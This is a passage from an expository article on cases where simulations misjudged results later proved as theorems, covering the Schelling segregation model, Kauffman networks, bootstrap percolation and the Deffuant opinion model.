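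Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, proved a simpler result for a board on which discontent agents move to random vacant squares: the final level of segregation changes in steps as the threshold rises. An agent with at most eight neighbours can have only 23 different shares of like neighbours, such as 1/4, 2/7 and 1/3. No possible share lies between 1/4 and 2/7, so thresholds of 0.26 and 0.28 give exactly the same run if the start and the seed are the same.

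Rifaki also used simulations to test a claim by Gauvin and colleagues, who had simulated boards up to 60 squares wide and concluded that the change from mixed to segregated resembles the critical point of the Ising model, where patches of every size appear. Rifaki found no sign of this on boards up to 320 squares wide. In a variant with larger neighbourhoods, boards 40 and 80 squares wide seemed to show critical behaviour, but the effect vanished when Rifaki included larger boards. This is good evidence against the earlier claim, but the staircase theorem does not disprove it, and still larger boards could in principle give a different result.

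### Whether the agents ever stop moving

In simulations of Schelling's model with swaps, the agents usually stop swapping. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor, 2018) proves that they always do, on any network, if the threshold is at most one half. The proof assumes that there are no vacancies and that two agents swap only if both strictly improve their share of like neighbours or reach the threshold.

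The proof uses the number of neighbouring pairs whose members are of different types. Suppose a star with three like and five unlike neighbours swaps with a distant zero that has two like and six unlike neighbours. Before the swap, the two agents belong to 5 + 6 = 11 unlike pairs. Afterwards, the star's three former like neighbours are unlike the zero that replaced it, and the zero's two are unlike the star, so there are 3 + 2 = 5 unlike pairs. Every swap lowers the count, because agents who move have more unlike neighbours than like ones. A board of 100 by 100 squares with joined edges has 40,000 neighbouring pairs, so there can be at most 40,000 swaps.

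Chauhan and colleagues proved that runs also stop at higher thresholds if every agent has the same number of neighbours, as on a ring. But Barmpalias and colleagues found that on the ring at thresholds above one half, agents almost certainly keep swapping forever. Both results are correct. They differ because only Barmpalias and colleagues allow swaps that leave an agent no better off.

*The Schelling model on ℤ* (Deijfen and Hirscher, 2019) shows that this choice also matters on an infinite line. Agents consider only their two nearest neighbours and are content if both share their type. If agents accept swaps that leave them no worse off and can move any distance, any two given places become ever more likely to hold the same type, but that type keeps changing forever. If the distance is limited, or if agents accept only swaps that leave them better off, the type at each place eventually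 stops changing.

The results above do not cover agents who move to empty places. For these agents, Chauhan and colleagues' proof that runs stop applies only to a ring with one neighbour on each side. If the agents also have favourite locations, some sequences of moves can repeat forever.

### Attractors that sampling missed

Stuart Kauffman introduced random Boolean networks in 1969 as a model of how genes switch one another on and off. Each of N genes has state 0 or 1 and takes inputs from K genes chosen at random. A randomly chosen rule determines each gene's next state from the states of its K inputs, and all genes update at once. Biologists often interpret a network's attractors (its fixed points and cycles) as types of cell, so they wanted to know how the number of attractors grows with the number of genes.

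Kauffman's original version has two inputs per gene and makes all 16 possible rules equally likely. Researchers ran each network from random starting configurations and counted the different attractors it reached. With up to 200 runs per network, the count seemed to grow like √N. A later study used 1,000 runs and found growth proportional to N.

Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, proved that the average number grows faster than any power of N. They counted the cycles of each length separately. For fixed points the answer is simple. Averaged over all random networks, each of the 2^N configurations is its own successor with probability 1/2^N, so there is one fixed point per network on average. For longer cycles, the average number eventually grows like a power of N:

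| Length of cycle | Power of N |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 7/3 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 11 | 31 |

For prime lengths L above 2 the power is (2^(L−1) − 1)/(3L), which has no upper limit. The total number of cycles therefore grows faster than any fixed power of N, since cycles of some single length will eventually outnumber it.

The simulations missed most attractors because the chance that a random start reaches an attractor equals the share of configurations that lead to it. Suppose a network has 1,000 attractors that each attract one configuration in 10,000. Together they attract a tenth of all configurations, but 100 runs would find only about ten of them. Samuelsson and Troein repeated the sampling with different numbers of runs per network. With 100 runs, they closely reproduced the √N pattern, but with up to 100,000 runs, the count grew much faster than √N.

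The old samples were still a fair guide to where a typical run ends. A moderate number of runs is enough to estimate a probability, but not to estimate the number of possible outcomes if many are rare. The theorem concerns the average number of attractors over random networks whose nodes all update simultaneously, so it doesn't determine the number in any particular network or under another update schedule.

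That average can be misleading because rare networks can dominate it. In *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential*, Fink and Sheldon (2023) studied the version with one input per gene. Its networks consist of loops with trees branching off them, and only the genes in loops, which copy or invert their input, affect the number of attractors. They proved that the average number of attractors grows like (2/√e)^N, or about 1.213^N, where N is the number of genes. A network of 10,000 genes has about 125 genes in loops on average. A network with exactly 125 has at most 2¹²⁵ attractors, or about 4 × 10³⁷, but the average over all networks of 10,000 genes is roughly 10⁸⁴⁰. Nearly all of that average comes from networks with about half their genes in loops, which random sampling would essentially never produce. Fink and Sheldon expect exponential growth with two inputs per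 gene as well, but have not proved it.

The same thing happens with the lengths of cycles. In *Permutation theory governs attractors of critical Boolean networks with connectivity one*, Bavisetty, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) proved that the average cycle length in a network is always between about 0.32 and 2 times the least common multiple of its loop lengths. That multiple is 41 for a single loop of 41 genes, but 30,030 if the same genes form loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Networks with unusually large multiples dominate the average across networks, so they warn that ordinary random sampling of networks can substantially underestimate it.

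### A constant that simulations put at less than half its value

Bootstrap percolation is a simple model of infection. Each cell of a board L cells wide starts infected with probability p, independently of the others. A healthy cell becomes infected once at least two of its four neighbours are infected, and no cell recovers. Mathematicians want to know how large p must be for the infection to fill the board.

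Early simulations suggested that, for some versions of the model, an infinite board fills up only if p exceeds some positive value. Aernout van Enter proved that for the two-neighbour rule on a flat board any positive p is enough. On a finite board, the required p shrinks slowly as L grows. Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, proved that the probability of filling the board goes to 1 if p ln L stays above a constant λ as L grows and p shrinks, and goes to 0 if it stays below λ. The constant is

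λ = π²/18 ≈ 0.548

Simulations of boards up to 28,800 cells wide had put the constant at 0.245 ± 0.015. For a board of that width, the simulated constant implies that about 2.4 per cent of cells must start infected, while the proved one implies 5.3 per cent. In a modified version, where a healthy cell needs at least one horizontal and one vertical infected neighbour to become infected, simulations gave 0.47, but the correct constant is π²/6, or about 1.645.

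The constant λ comes from how an infected patch grows. A square patch k cells wide can expand if the row next to it contains at least one infected cell, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Under the two-neighbour rule, the patch can also jump over a single empty row. Expansion is unlikely for a small patch but almost certain once k is much larger than 1/p, so the board fills if a patch somewhere reaches that size. The probability of this at any given place is roughly exp(−2λ/p), and there are L² places, so the board is likely to fill once L² × exp(−2λ/p) reaches about 1. Taking logarithms gives p ln L ≈ λ.

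This calculation assumes that the patch stays almost square. Gravner and Holroyd (2007), in *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation*, showed that it can also grow for a while in only one direction and catch up in the other later. Each such route is less likely than steady growth, but there are so many that together they make survival considerably more likely. Boards therefore fill at smaller values of p than the limiting formula predicts. They proved that the gap between p ln L and λ is at least c/√(ln L) for some constant c. Halving this bound requires raising L to the fourth power, which means going from a board 28,800 cells wide to one about 7 × 10¹⁷ cells wide. For the modified version, they proved that p ln L is still at least 1 per cent below its limit when L is 10³⁰⁰⁰.

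Researchers could not see this problem in the simulated transition, because for a board of a given size, the range of p over which filling changes from unlikely to likely is much narrower than the distance from the limit. They could therefore locate the transition precisely on every board and still be far from λ. Some who knew the correct constant fitted a curve to the simulated gap and concluded that it shrinks like (ln L)^(−0.2). *Fredrickson–Andersen model in two dimensions* (2022) includes a theorem that implies the gap shrinks like (ln L)^(−0.5), so the exponent they fitted to the simulations was also wrong.

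Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024), in *Bootstrap percolation is local*, then found the size of the correction. On an infinite board, the time until the infection reaches a given cell is approximately

exp(0.548/p − 7.05/√p)

The second term is larger than the first unless p is below about 0.006, and direct simulations had not used values of p below about 0.016. The second term shrinks to a tenth of the first when p is about 0.00006, which corresponds to a board roughly 10³⁵⁰⁰ cells wide.

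Hartarsky and Teixeira also proved that, for this purpose, it is enough to follow the growth of a single patch. This let them replace random runs with an exact calculation in which the amount of computation grows only like 1/p². They applied it to a closely related model in which a cell becomes infected when the other three cells of a two-by-two block are infected. In that model, p times the logarithm of the infection time should approach π²/6, or 1.645. Their calculations give 1.11 at p = 1/64, near the limit of direct simulation, 1.48 at p = 1/1,024, and 1.63 at p = 1/131,072. The calculation took a day on a computer with one ordinary graphics card. A direct simulation at the smallest p would need a number of random draws with nearly 57,000 digits.

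For a board 28,800 cells wide, the simulations are still a better guide than Holroyd's limit. Gravner and Holroyd note that some physical applications involve widths of about 10¹⁰, which is also far too small for the limiting formula to be accurate.

### Opinions that meet in the middle

In the Deffuant model, each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1. When two neighbours meet and their opinions differ by no more than a confidence bound θ, each opinion moves towards the other by a fixed fraction of the difference, at most one half. Otherwise neither changes. Simulations on several kinds of network suggested that all agents eventually agree if θ is above 1/2 and that separate camps remain if it is below.

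Nicolas Lanchier proved a theorem about the Deffuant model for an infinite line of agents whose starting opinions are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Further results on consensus formation in the Deffuant model* (2013) restates the theorem. Every opinion converges to 1/2 if θ is above 1/2. If θ is below 1/2, the line splits into infinitely many finite groups, each of which agrees internally. The result holds for any permitted size of compromise.

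The critical value of θ is 1/2 because repeated compromises pull large groups towards the average opinion, which is 1/2, and nobody starts more than 1/2 away from it. If θ is above 1/2, such a group can therefore draw in any neighbour. If θ is smaller, some agents near 0 or 1 have moderate neighbours on both sides whose opinions stay more than θ away, and these agents split the line into separate groups. Olle Häggström made this precise with "flat points", places where the starting opinions average close to 1/2 over every stretch around them. The opinion at a flat point can never move far from 1/2.

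The proof works on a line because one stubborn agent is enough to separate the two sides. On a grid, opinions can spread around such an agent, and *Overly determined agents prevent consensus in a generalized Deffuant model on ℤ* (2016) describes Häggström's ideas as largely limited to paths. Simulations therefore still provide most of the evidence for other networks. *The Deffuant model on ℤ with higher-dimensional opinion spaces* (2014) also left open what happens on the line when θ is exactly 1/2.

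The agreement between runs and theorem also depends on opinions having fixed limits. Suppose instead that starting opinions follow a normal distribution and θ is ten standard deviations. A simulation with 1,000 agents will practically always end in consensus, because no two agents start that far apart. On the infinite line, some agents start further than that from everyone around them, and *Overly determined agents* extends the theorem to show that consensus then fails for every finite θ.
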